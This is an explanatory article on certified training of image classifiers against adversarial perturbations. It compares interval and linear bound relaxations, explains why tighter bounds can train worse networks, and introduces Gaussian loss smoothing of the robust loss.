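# Gaussian loss smoothing for certified training: zeroth-order and first-order methods compared

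## Certified training and the bounds it uses

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a verifier can later prove, for individual inputs, that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. They minimise a loss computed from mathematical bounds on the network's output. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds in use have tended to produce the best networks. Gaussian loss smoothing (GLS) aims to fix this by replacing the loss at the current weights with the average loss over Gaussian noise added to the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) applies GLS to certified training in two forms, one that requires only loss values and one that requires gradients.

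Certified training addresses the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and that the network then misclassifies. Proving anything about such inputs requires a limit on the size of the alteration. Usually, each pixel can change independently by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs then form a box around the image $x$, $\mathcal{B}^\epsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.1 on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) is a tenth of the way from black to white. A radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) is two steps in the pixel values of an ordinary 8-bit image.

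Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched the box for a mistake. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that every input in the box gets the same class. The last two measures estimate the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Adversarial accuracy can overestimate this share because the attack may miss a mistake, while certified accuracy can underestimate it because the verifier may be too weak to find a proof.

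### The robust loss

A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $y_i$, its logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a true class $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(y,t)=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t}e^{\,y_i-y_t}\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the differences $y_i-y_t$. Robust training minimises the largest value this loss takes in the box. Computing that value exactly is intractable in general (the underlying verification problem is NP-complete), so training methods approximate it from above or below.

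Certified training approximates it from above. Suppose some bounding method supplies numbers $\overline{d}_i$ such that $y_i(x')-y_t(x')\le\overline{d}_i$ for every $x'$ in the box. Put them into the cross-entropy in place of the differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t}e^{\,\overline{d}_i}\Big).$$

The exponential and the logarithm are increasing, so $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is at least as large as the true worst-case loss over the box. If every $\overline{d}_i$ is negative, the network predicts the true class everywhere in the box, and the bounds certify the input.

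Take three classes, with bounds of −3 and 0.5 for the two wrong ones. The robust loss is $\ln(1+e^{-3}+e^{0.5})\approx 0.99$, and the bounds fail to certify the input, on account of the second class. A training step that brings 0.5 down to −0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.50 and certifies it. (The robust loss can overshoot the worst case even when each $\overline{d}_i$ is exact, because two classes may reach their maxima at different points of the box.)

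Adversarial training runs an attack to find an input with high loss, then trains on that input. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input to raise the loss and clips the result back into the box. The loss at one point cannot exceed the maximum over the box, so the method minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that reducing a lower bound guarantees nothing about the maximum. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), using a small convolutional network that seemed robust and an image of an eight. With 200 steps and 10 random restarts, PGD found no perturbation of size 0.1 that changed the network's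 classification, but exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

The gap can be very large over a whole test set. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on MNIST against PGD at radius 0.3. It classified 91.0% of test images correctly under attack, but the best of the five relaxations they tried certified only 11.9%. With certified training, the same architecture reached a certified accuracy of 69.8% to 86.8%, depending on the relaxation. For many of the images that the adversarially trained network left uncertified, the bounds were too loose to show whether an adversarial example existed. A useful training method has to make the network robust and the bounds tight, and adversarial training works only on robustness.

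In practice, few people minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}$ alone from the first step, because the bounds of an untrained network are so loose that training on them at the full radius is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore raise $\epsilon$ slowly from 0 and mix in the ordinary loss, with a weight that falls from 1 to, typically, 1/2. The strongest recent methods do not guarantee that the training loss is an upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes them as losses that can be tuned continuously between the adversarial loss and the loss from certified bounds. The robustness proof is still rigorous, because it comes from a verifier that runs after training.

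### The relaxations

The result then depends on how one computes the $\overline{d}_i$. Consider a network of affine layers (multiply by a weight matrix, add a bias) and ReLUs, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\max(v,0)$. Only the ReLUs are non-linear. Suppose the input $v$ to a ReLU stays within $[l,u]$. If $l\ge 0$, the ReLU outputs $v$ unchanged, and if $u\le 0$, it outputs 0. In both cases it is linear over the range and is called stable. An unstable ReLU has $l<0<u$, so its graph bends inside the range. A convex relaxation replaces this graph with a convex region that contains it. Bounds computed this way are always valid, but how loose they are depends on the region and on how much of the dependence between neurons the method keeps.

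Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps none of that dependence. It tracks one interval per neuron. For an affine layer $Wv+b$ with $l\le v\le u$ it gives

$$W\tfrac{l+u}{2}+b-|W|\tfrac{u-l}{2}\;\le\;Wv+b\;\le\;W\tfrac{l+u}{2}+b+|W|\tfrac{u-l}{2},$$

where $|W|$ takes the absolute value of each entry. The centre of the box goes through the layer as usual, and the half-widths go through $|W|$. At a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as two forward passes through the network.

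A one-input example shows how IBP loses precision. Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$, let $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$, and let $y=a-b$, which is always 0. Under IBP, $x+2$ lies in $[1,3]$, so $a$ and $b$ each lie in $[1,3]$, and the formula for $a-b$ returns $[1-3,\,3-1]=[-2,2]$. The two intervals don't capture the fact that $a$ and $b$ move together. Linear bounds do, because both ReLUs are stable, so $a=x+2$ and $b=x+2$ hold exactly, and $y=(x+2)-(x+2)=0$.

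Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss of precision only at the end of the network, where they merge the last affine layer with the difference $y_i-y_t$ and bound the result in a single step. For example, suppose the last hidden neuron $h$ lies in $[0,1]$ and the logits are $y_t=3h$ and $y_i=2h$. Bounding each logit separately gives $y_i-y_t\le 2$, while the merged expression is $-h$, which is at most 0.

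HBox keeps affine layers and stable ReLUs as exact linear expressions and uses the interval $[0,u]$ only for unstable ReLUs, so it finds $y=0$ in the example. It is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any network it certifies every input that IBP certifies. No other pair among IBP, HBox, CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly has such a strict order.

CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly handle unstable ReLUs with more care. Both trap the ReLU between two lines that still depend on $v$:

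$$\lambda v\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 keeps it below the graph. The rule for choosing it is $\lambda=1$ if $|u|>|l|$ and $\lambda=0$ otherwise, which makes the area between the lines as small as possible. To see why, note that the gap between them is $\lambda|l|$ at the left end and $(1-\lambda)u$ at the right end, so the area is

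$$\frac{u-l}{2}\big(\lambda|l|+(1-\lambda)u\big).$$

This area is linear in $\lambda$, so its minimum is at $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=1$. For $v$ in $[-1,3]$, the area is 2 with slope 1 and 6 with slope 0. The slope of the lower line jumps between 0 and 1 when a small change in $l$ or $u$ crosses the point where $|u|=|l|$.

To bound the output using these lines, the method works backwards from the quantity of interest, say $y_i-y_t$, written as a linear expression in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. This gives a linear expression one layer earlier, and the substitution repeats until only the input remains. The maximum of $c^\top x'+k$ over the box is $c^\top x+\epsilon\|c\|_1+k$, so the last step is exact. Zhang, Weng and colleagues published this method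 as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) is mathematically the same.

The lines that bound an unstable ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, which DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP compute differently. DeepPoly runs the backward substitution for every neuron in every layer, so its runtime grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes $l$ and $u$ from a fast IBP pass and runs the substitution once, for the output, so its runtime grows linearly. Wider intervals leave more area between the lines, and CROWN-IBP's bounds are usually looser than DeepPoly's and tighter than IBP's.

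Since any slope in $[0,1]$ is safe, nothing obliges one to minimise area neuron by neuron when the bound that matters is at the output. alpha-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient steps on the output bound, afresh for each input. DeepPoly is the special case with no steps, and each step adds a full backward pass, as the description in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) makes explicit. (Balauca and colleagues treat alpha-CROWN as non-differentiable, and train with it only by the method that needs no gradients.)

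A small change to the example shows how the optimisation can tighten the bounds. Let $a$ and $b$ both be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, again with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, so that both ReLUs are unstable. IBP and HBox put each in $[0,1]$ and get $y\in[-1,1]$. DeepPoly has $l=-1$ and $u=1$, sets $\lambda=0$, and gets $y\le (x+1)/2-0\le 1$, which is no improvement. For a general slope, the bound is $y\le (x+1)/2-\lambda x$, and its maximum over the box is $\tfrac12+|\tfrac12-\lambda|$. Gradient steps can move $\lambda$ to $\tfrac12$ and shrink the range to $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$. No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can do better here, because at $x=0$ the convex region still allows $a=\tfrac12$ and $b=0$.

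| Relaxation | Treatment of an unstable ReLU | Origin of $l$ and $u$ | $y$ with ReLU(x+2) | $y$ with ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | interval [0, u] | intervals, layer by layer | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| HBox | interval [0, u] | linear expressions | 0 | [−1, 1] |
| CROWN-IBP | two lines, lower slope 0 or 1 | IBP | 0 | [−1, 1] |
| DeepPoly | two lines, lower slope 0 or 1 | backward substitution for every neuron | 0 | [−1, 1] |
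| alpha-CROWN | two lines, lower slope optimised | backward substitution for every neuron | 0 | [−½, ½] |

### Measuring tightness

No proof ranks most of these relaxations, so researchers compare them by experiment. Jovanović and colleagues take one trained network and record, at 100 radii as the radius grows from 0, the share of the test set that each relaxation certifies. Their tightness score is the area under the curve of this share against the radius. A tighter relaxation scores higher because its curve falls later. On a convolutional network with ordinary training on MNIST, and radii up to 0.07, the scores were 0.73 for IBP, 1.76 for HBox, 2.15 for CROWN-IBP and 3.36 for DeepPoly. With certified accuracy in percent, dividing a score by 100 gives roughly the average radius up to which the relaxation certifies an image, which is 0.007 for IBP and 0.034 for DeepPoly.

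The scores are meaningful only for a fixed network. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the measurement on eight combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. IBP came last and DeepPoly first every time, but HBox beat CROWN-IBP in three of the eight, contrary to the usual ranking.

On networks trained with IBP, IBP bounds can even be tighter than CROWN bounds. Zhang et al. (2019) trained a four-layer network on MNIST with IBP. At radius 0.3, IBP bounds certified 89.3% of the test images and CROWN bounds only 34.7%. One way this can happen is that CROWN's lower bound for a ReLU can be a line with slope 1, which is negative for negative inputs. For $v$ in $[-1,3]$, this line allows an output of −1, which IBP rules out. Training on IBP bounds also adapts the weights to tighten those bounds, but does nothing comparable for the others.

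In their main comparison, Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, which mixes up how robust a network is with how well it suits that relaxation. Balauca and colleagues instead verified every network with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, whatever relaxation was used in training.

### Complete verification

A relaxation is sound but incomplete. If it certifies an input, the property holds. If it does not, the outcome is "unknown", as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) puts it. A complete verifier continues until it has an answer. MN-BaB, which Ferrari, Müller and colleagues introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), does this by branch and bound. It first tries a relaxation that adds constraints tying several neurons together.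 If the bounds are too loose, it picks an unstable ReLU with input $v$ and splits the problem into the cases $v\ge 0$ and $v<0$. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten, and the procedure repeats on whatever remains unproved.

In the limit, branch and bound splits every ReLU. The network is then linear on each piece, and the bounds are exact as long as their computation includes the constraints that define the piece. For $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, one split at $x=0$ is enough. Both terms equal $x$ when $x\ge 0$ and 0 when $x\le 0$, so $y$ is 0 throughout.

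That guarantee assumes unlimited time, but the number of pieces can double with every round of splitting. In practice, verifiers stop at a time limit, and an input without a finished proof does not count as certified. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, Ferrari and colleagues report that MN-BaB certified 78.3% for one network at radius 0.30, close to the empirical ceiling of 78.6%. For another network at radius 0.18, it certified 19.2% against a ceiling of 37.3%.

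Certified accuracy from a complete verifier is thus still a lower bound in practice, and a network that is easy to verify can score higher than an equally robust one that is hard to verify. This matters little for the networks of Balauca and colleagues, because their certified and adversarial accuracies always differ by less than three percentage points, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

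### Smoothing weights and smoothing inputs

Randomized smoothing has a similar name to Gaussian loss smoothing but certifies robustness in a quite different way. As described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), it adds Gaussian noise to the input while the model is in use. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class, and the size of the majority determines a radius within which that answer holds. The certificate is probabilistic because the votes are a sample. Jovanović and colleagues say the method scales better than convex relaxations but requires extra computation for every prediction. According to De Palma, it is most effective when perturbations are limited by their Euclidean length, whereas the box $\mathcal{B}^\epsilon(x)$ limits each pixel separately.

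Balauca and colleagues call their gradient-based variant randomized gradient smoothing, which can be confused with randomized smoothing, a certification method that classifies noisy copies of an image. They credit the variant to a 2012 optimisation paper by Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright, *Randomized smoothing for stochastic optimization*. Gaussian loss smoothing adds noise to the weights, and only during training. The finished network has fixed weights and classifies an image in a single forward pass without noise. Its certificate comes from MN-BaB and is deterministic, so if the verifier certifies an image at radius 0.1, no perturbation within that radius changes the predicted class.

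## Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

On any fixed network, a tighter relaxation usually certifies more inputs, so training on tighter bounds ought to give higher certified accuracy. In practice, IBP, the loosest relaxation, usually gives the highest. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. They tested it with IBP, HBox, CROWN-IBP, DeepPoly and a fifth relaxation, DeepZ, which traps an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

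$$\lambda v\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\;\le\;\lambda (v-l),\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l}.$$

The upper line is the same as DeepPoly's. The lower line has slope $u/(u-l)$, where DeepPoly's has slope 0 or 1.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent after training with each relaxation. The radius is 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and 8/255 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. "Dense" is a five-layer fully connected network, and the other columns are small convolutional networks. The tightness scores come from the MNIST convolutional network after ordinary training.

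| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | MNIST, dense | FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, dense | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| HBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 57.0 | 47.1 | 39.6 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | out of memory |

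IBP comes first in five of the six columns. Its lead is solid on the MNIST convolutional network, where ten runs with different random seeds averaged 86.1%. Its lead is less solid on the dense network, where its 74.0% is the best of ten runs that averaged 70.7%, and CROWN-IBP reached 70.5% in its only run.

The paradox also depends on the radius. On the dense MNIST network at radius 0.1, IBP had the second-lowest certified accuracy (89.5%) and DeepZ had the highest (92.5%). The paradox has persisted at large radii, where *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still describes IBP-based methods as giving the best results.

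### The effect of the verifier

Part of the gap may come from the verifier, since Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the same relaxation used to train it. The choice of verifier can greatly change the result. For the MNIST convolutional network trained with DeepPoly, DeepPoly certifies 70.2% of the test images, while IBP certifies none.

A complete verifier would remove this dependence, given enough time. Jovanović and colleagues did not use one, but they did attack every network with PGD, and no verifier can certify an image on which an attack succeeds. On the MNIST convolutional network, adversarial accuracy was 84.3% for DeepPoly and 84.5% for CROWN-IBP. Both are below the 86.8% that IBP had already certified, so these two would stay behind IBP under any verifier, though DeepPoly's deficit could shrink from 16.6 points to 2.5. DeepZ and HBox had adversarial accuracies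 of 87.0% and 87.9%, so a complete verifier could in principle put either of them ahead. On SVHN, CROWN-IBP reached 37.2% under attack against 30.9% for IBP, and the order there is open too. (When Balauca and colleagues re-tested the paradox on MNIST with MN-BaB, IBP still came first under ordinary training.)

### What a perfect optimiser would achieve

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best achievable result cannot get worse when the relaxation gets strictly tighter. Let $\mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r)$ be the share of a set of examples that relaxation $r$ certifies at radius $\epsilon$ on a network with weights $\theta$. If $r_1$ is strictly tighter than $r_2$, then

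$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r_1)\;\ge\;\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r_2).$$

The proof starts from the weights where $r_2$ certifies the most examples. With those weights, $r_1$ certifies at least as many examples, so with its own best weights it must also certify at least as many.

HBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so the theorem applies to this pair, and the experiments illustrate it. HBox certifies 86.8% of the test images on the convolutional network trained with IBP, and only 83.7% on the one trained with HBox. Weights with a higher HBox certification rate therefore exist, but training with HBox did not find them. On the dense network, the shortfall was 17 points.

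Training minimises the robust loss, not the certified share, but the same argument applies because tighter bounds give a lower or equal loss for any weights. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient-based training finds worse weights when the relaxation is tighter. The theorem alone does not quite establish this. It concerns one fixed set of examples, so a network could in principle reach a lower training loss and still do worse on new images. The theorem also does not cover the comparison between DeepPoly and IBP, because neither is strictly tighter than the other.

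### Jumps in the loss

One reason for the optimiser's trouble is that some relaxations produce a loss that jumps as the weights change. A network with a single weight $w$ is enough to show it:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1,\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

The input to the ReLU ranges from $l=w-1$ to $u=w+1$. For $w$ between −1 and 0, $|l|$ is at least as large as $u$, so DeepPoly chooses the lower line with slope 0 and the lower bound on $y$ is 1. Once $w$ is above 0, $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and the slope becomes 1. The bound is then the smallest value of $(x+w)+1$, which is $w$. Altogether,

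$$\underline{y}(w)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\le 0,\\ w & \text{if } w>0.\end{cases}$$

Just to the right of zero, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0, even though the true minimum of $y$ is 1 for every $w$ up to 1 and IBP computes it exactly.

Balauca and colleagues use this bound as a toy loss, treating it as the quantity to minimise. Suppose gradient descent starts at $w=0.6$ with a step size of 0.25. The slope is 1, so $w$ moves to 0.35, then 0.10, then −0.15. The bound falls from 0.6 to 0.10 and then leaps to 1. To the left of zero the gradient is 0, so $w$ never moves again. At $w=0.10$ the slope was still 1, as it is everywhere to the right of zero, and gave no warning of the jump. (Averaging the bound over Gaussian noise in $w$ makes it continuous.)

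In real training, the loss falls as the lower bound on the true class's score rises, but the gradient doesn't capture sudden jumps up or down. Jovanović and colleagues show this on a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, using gradient steps to raise the lower bound on one output. With DeepPoly, the optimiser crossed a sudden drop in the bound and finished below the value it reached with IBP, even though DeepPoly's landscape contained a higher point. They chose this network from several because it showed the problem most clearly, so the example doesn't indicate how often the problem occurs.

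The HBox bound jumps at a different point. Consider $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, which is always 0. For $w$ between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are unstable and HBox bounds each by $[0,1+w]$, so the lower bound on $y$ is $-(1+w)$. This bound approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1, then jumps to 0 at $w=1$, where the ReLUs become stable and HBox treats them exactly.

In a large network, a jump can occur whenever a neuron reaches $|l|=u$ under DeepPoly, or $l=0$ under HBox. CROWN-IBP has DeepPoly's jumps because it uses the same lines for the final bounds. IBP never jumps because all its operations are continuous in the weights. DeepZ is continuous too. Its slope $\lambda$ tends to 1 as $l$ approaches 0, and to 0 as $u$ approaches 0, so both lines converge to the exact function as the ReLU becomes stable.

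Jovanović and colleagues looked for jumps in the loss during training by computing it at 500 points on a short line through the current weights, along the gradient. They counted a jump where the loss changed between two adjacent points by over ten times as much as it did between neighbouring pairs. HBox had most of its jumps early, while many ReLUs were switching between stable and unstable. DeepPoly had more later on. After training, a check on one input found few jumps left in networks trained with HBox or DeepPoly under their own relaxation. They infer that the damage happened earlier in training, which is plausible but can't be confirmed by checking the final networks.

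### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ has no jumps and still trains worse than IBP in every column of the table. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, by which they mean how far from linear the bounds are as functions of the weights. In the one-weight network, DeepZ's lower slope is $\lambda=(1+w)/2$ for $w$ between −1 and 1, and its lower bound on $y$ is

$$\frac{(1+w)(w-1)}{2}+1=\frac{w^2+1}{2}.$$

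This curve joins the value 1 continuously at both ends, but it dips to ½ at $w=0$, where IBP's bound stays flat at 1. The dip arises because the bound multiplies the slope by the ReLU's input, and both depend on $w$.

Such products accumulate with depth. To measure the effect, Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights by an amount $\delta$ along the gradient and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. For IBP and HBox it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$.

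For DeepPoly and DeepZ, the first ReLU layer gives degree 2. The next affine layer adds up $M$ such ratios, where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer. Putting them over a common denominator raises the degree to as much as $2M$. From then on, if the bounds entering a ReLU have degree $N$, the slope $u/(u-l)$ can have degree $2N$, and its product with the input has degree $3N$. Each further pair of a ReLU layer and an affine layer thus multiplies the degree by up to $3M$. After $B$ further pairs it is at most

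$$2\cdot 3^{B}M^{B+1}.$$

With 100 neurons per layer, this is 60,000 for one further pair and 18 million for two. CROWN-IBP takes $l$ and $u$ from IBP, which keeps their degree at 1, so each ReLU adds 1 to the degree instead of tripling it. This gives 20,100 for one further pair.

A higher degree allows more local optima where gradient descent can get stuck, and Balauca and colleagues interpret sensitivity as the number of local minima. These figures are only upper bounds, though. A function of very high degree can be almost linear over the range an optimiser explores, depending on its coefficients.

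DeepZ is continuous but sensitive, while HBox is discontinuous but not sensitive. Both do worse than IBP on every network in the table, which suggests that either discontinuity or sensitivity alone is enough to spoil training. The two properties otherwise predict little, since CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive but still beats DeepZ on every network. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP's lower degree could explain this.

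Another weakness of this explanation is that only IBP avoids both problems, so any other property unique to IBP would fit the results equally well. For example, IBP-based training tightens its own bounds, an effect that *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) did not find with other training methods. This helps explain how IBP succeeds despite its low tightness score, but not why HBox performs worse even though it is tighter than IBP on the same weights.

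The ranking mostly held when Jovanović and colleagues changed the initialisation, regularisation, learning rate, optimiser and amount of data. The clearest exception was again on the dense MNIST network, where doubling the learning rate cut IBP to 61.1% and left CROWN-IBP at 70.3%.

### Smoothness of the loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar diagnosis by measuring how much the training loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. They compared IBP, CROWN-IBP and CAP, which is equivalent to DeepZ, on CIFAR-10, raising the radius gradually to 8/255. At small radii, CAP and CROWN-IBP had lower losses than IBP, as expected from their tighter bounds. By 8/255, IBP had the lowest loss. Its loss had varied little along the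 gradient direction throughout training, while the other two had rougher losses and less stable gradients.

Lee and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on the linear form of the bounds. Every relaxation in the comparison produces an upper bound $g^\top x'+b$, where $g$ and $b$ depend on the weights. They prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two settings of the weights, and this limit grows with how fast and how unevenly $g$ changes. IBP uses constant bounds at every ReLU, so $g$ is 0 and the terms that depend on how $g$ changes vanish.

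The proof assumes that the gradient of $b$ and the class probabilities computed from the bounds are Lipschitz continuous in the weights, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that HBox, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP violate this assumption because their bounds can jump as the weights change. They are right, so the theorem does not cover CROWN-IBP, one of the methods Lee and colleagues set out to explain. The objection does not affect Lee and colleagues' measurements, which do not rely on the assumption.

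They also designed a relaxation to be tight and smooth. It takes $l$ and $u$ from IBP, as CROWN-IBP does, but chooses the lower slope of each unstable ReLU by starting from a random slope and taking one large gradient step on the loss. This step moves most slopes to 0. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for a small CIFAR-10 network, converted from their error rates. Each method is certified with its own bounds.

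| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP (DeepZ) | Tight and smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| 4/255 | 37.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| 6/255 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 33.1 |
| 8/255 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| 16/255 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 22.1 |

CAP leads IBP by almost seven points at the smallest radius but trails it at 6/255 and above. The new relaxation is within a point of the best method at 2/255 and leads at every larger radius, though it beats IBP by only 0.4 points at 16/255.

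Lee and colleagues suggest that training with tight but rough bounds settles early on weights that suit a small radius and cannot move away from them as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that the weight norms of networks trained with linear relaxations stayed constant or even shrank during training, and conjectured that these relaxations over-regularise the network, especially at large radii. Lee and colleagues think this over-regularisation may result from the early overfitting to a small radius.

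### Attempts to repair the relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues tried to design relaxations without the jumps and sensitivity that may hurt training, but none of their 19 modified relaxations beat IBP's reported results on MNIST at radius 0.3. They combined different lower and upper lines for unstable, active and inactive ReLUs, discarded the unsound and plainly inferior combinations, and added some variants with gradual switching or IBP intervals. The table lists six of the 19 that start from DeepPoly, which they call CROWN.

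| Relaxation | Lower bound of a ReLU | Dense | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | slope 0 or 1 when unstable | 57.3 | 70.2 |
| CROWN-1 | slope 1 when unstable | 28.0 | 61.8 |
| CROWN-1-C | slope 1 when unstable or inactive | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| CROWN-0 | slope 0 when unstable | 44.6 | 82.6 |
| CROWN-0-C | as CROWN-0, and the constant l when active | 72.4 | 85.2 |
| CROWN-Soft | gradual change between slopes 0 and 1 | 65.5 | 73.0 |
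| CROWN-Soft-IBP | as CROWN-Soft, with l and u from IBP | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| IBP | ReLU(l) | 74.0 | 86.8 |

CROWN-1 fixes the slope of the lower bound at 1, which removes the jump at $|l|=u$ but creates another at $u=0$. For example, a ReLU whose input ranges from −4 to just below 0 is inactive, and its lower bound is 0. If the top of the range moves just above 0, the ReLU becomes unstable, and the slope-1 line drops the lower bound to −4. CROWN-1-C removes this jump by using the slope-1 line for inactive ReLUs as well. This makes the bounds continuous, but so loose that training collapses.

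CROWN-Soft and CROWN-Soft-IBP support the diagnosis better. Replacing the sudden switch with a gradual one raised certified accuracy on both networks, and computing $l$ and $u$ with IBP, which lowers the sensitivity, raised it again. CROWN-0-C came closest to IBP. On the dense network, its 72.4% exceeds IBP's ten-run average of 70.7%, so the claim that no repair beat IBP there depends on comparing single runs with IBP's best seed. CROWN-0-C resembles Lee and colleagues' relaxation, in which most lower slopes are 0.

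Jovanović and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding jumps to IBP. They first widened the interval before every ReLU from $[l,u]$ to $[l-\omega,u+\omega]$. In a second version, the extra width on each side varied between 0 and $\omega$ in a sawtooth pattern, with $F$ jumps per unit of $l$ or $u$. The sawtooth version is always tighter than the constant one, but discontinuous. Neither could be expected to beat IBP, since both are looser.

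With $\omega=1$, the constant version certified 80.0% on average over four seeds. The sawtooth version certified 81.8% with $F=1$, 79.9% with $F=100$ and 57.0% with $F=1000$. The benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from very many. At $\omega=0.01$, the number of jumps hardly affected the result. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the jumps, because the lower end of the interval has slope $1+\omega F$ between them. Raising $F$ therefore also makes the local gradient much steeper than the overall trend.

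In *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, Jovanović (2022) considers keeping the existing relaxations and changing the training procedure more promising. One such change starts training on CROWN-IBP's bounds and gradually shifts to IBP's. Compared with IBP, it raised certified accuracy from 74.0% to 77.9% on the dense MNIST network and from 29.0% to 30.3% on CIFAR-10. Gaussian loss smoothing also changes the training procedure, but can use the tight relaxation throughout training.

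## What Gaussian smoothing does to the loss, and how much noise to use

In place of the robust loss $L(\theta)$ at weights $\theta$, Gaussian loss smoothing minimises the smoothed loss

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+e)\big],\qquad e\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise vector $e$ has one independent entry per weight, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise scale. If the loss drops suddenly at some setting of the weights, the smoothed loss falls gradually as $\theta$ approaches that setting, because more of the noisy copies of $\theta$ land past the drop. Computing the average over the noise exactly is infeasible for a real network, so PGPE and RGS work from samples.

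### A gradient without derivatives of the loss

Write $t=\theta+e$ for the noisy weights and $p_\sigma$ for the density of the noise. Then

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\int L(t)\,p_\sigma(t-\theta)\,dt.$$

The weights $\theta$ now appear only inside the Gaussian density, which is smooth. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p_\sigma(t-\theta)\,(t-\theta)/\sigma^2$, and putting this under the integral gives

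$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+e)\,e\big].$$

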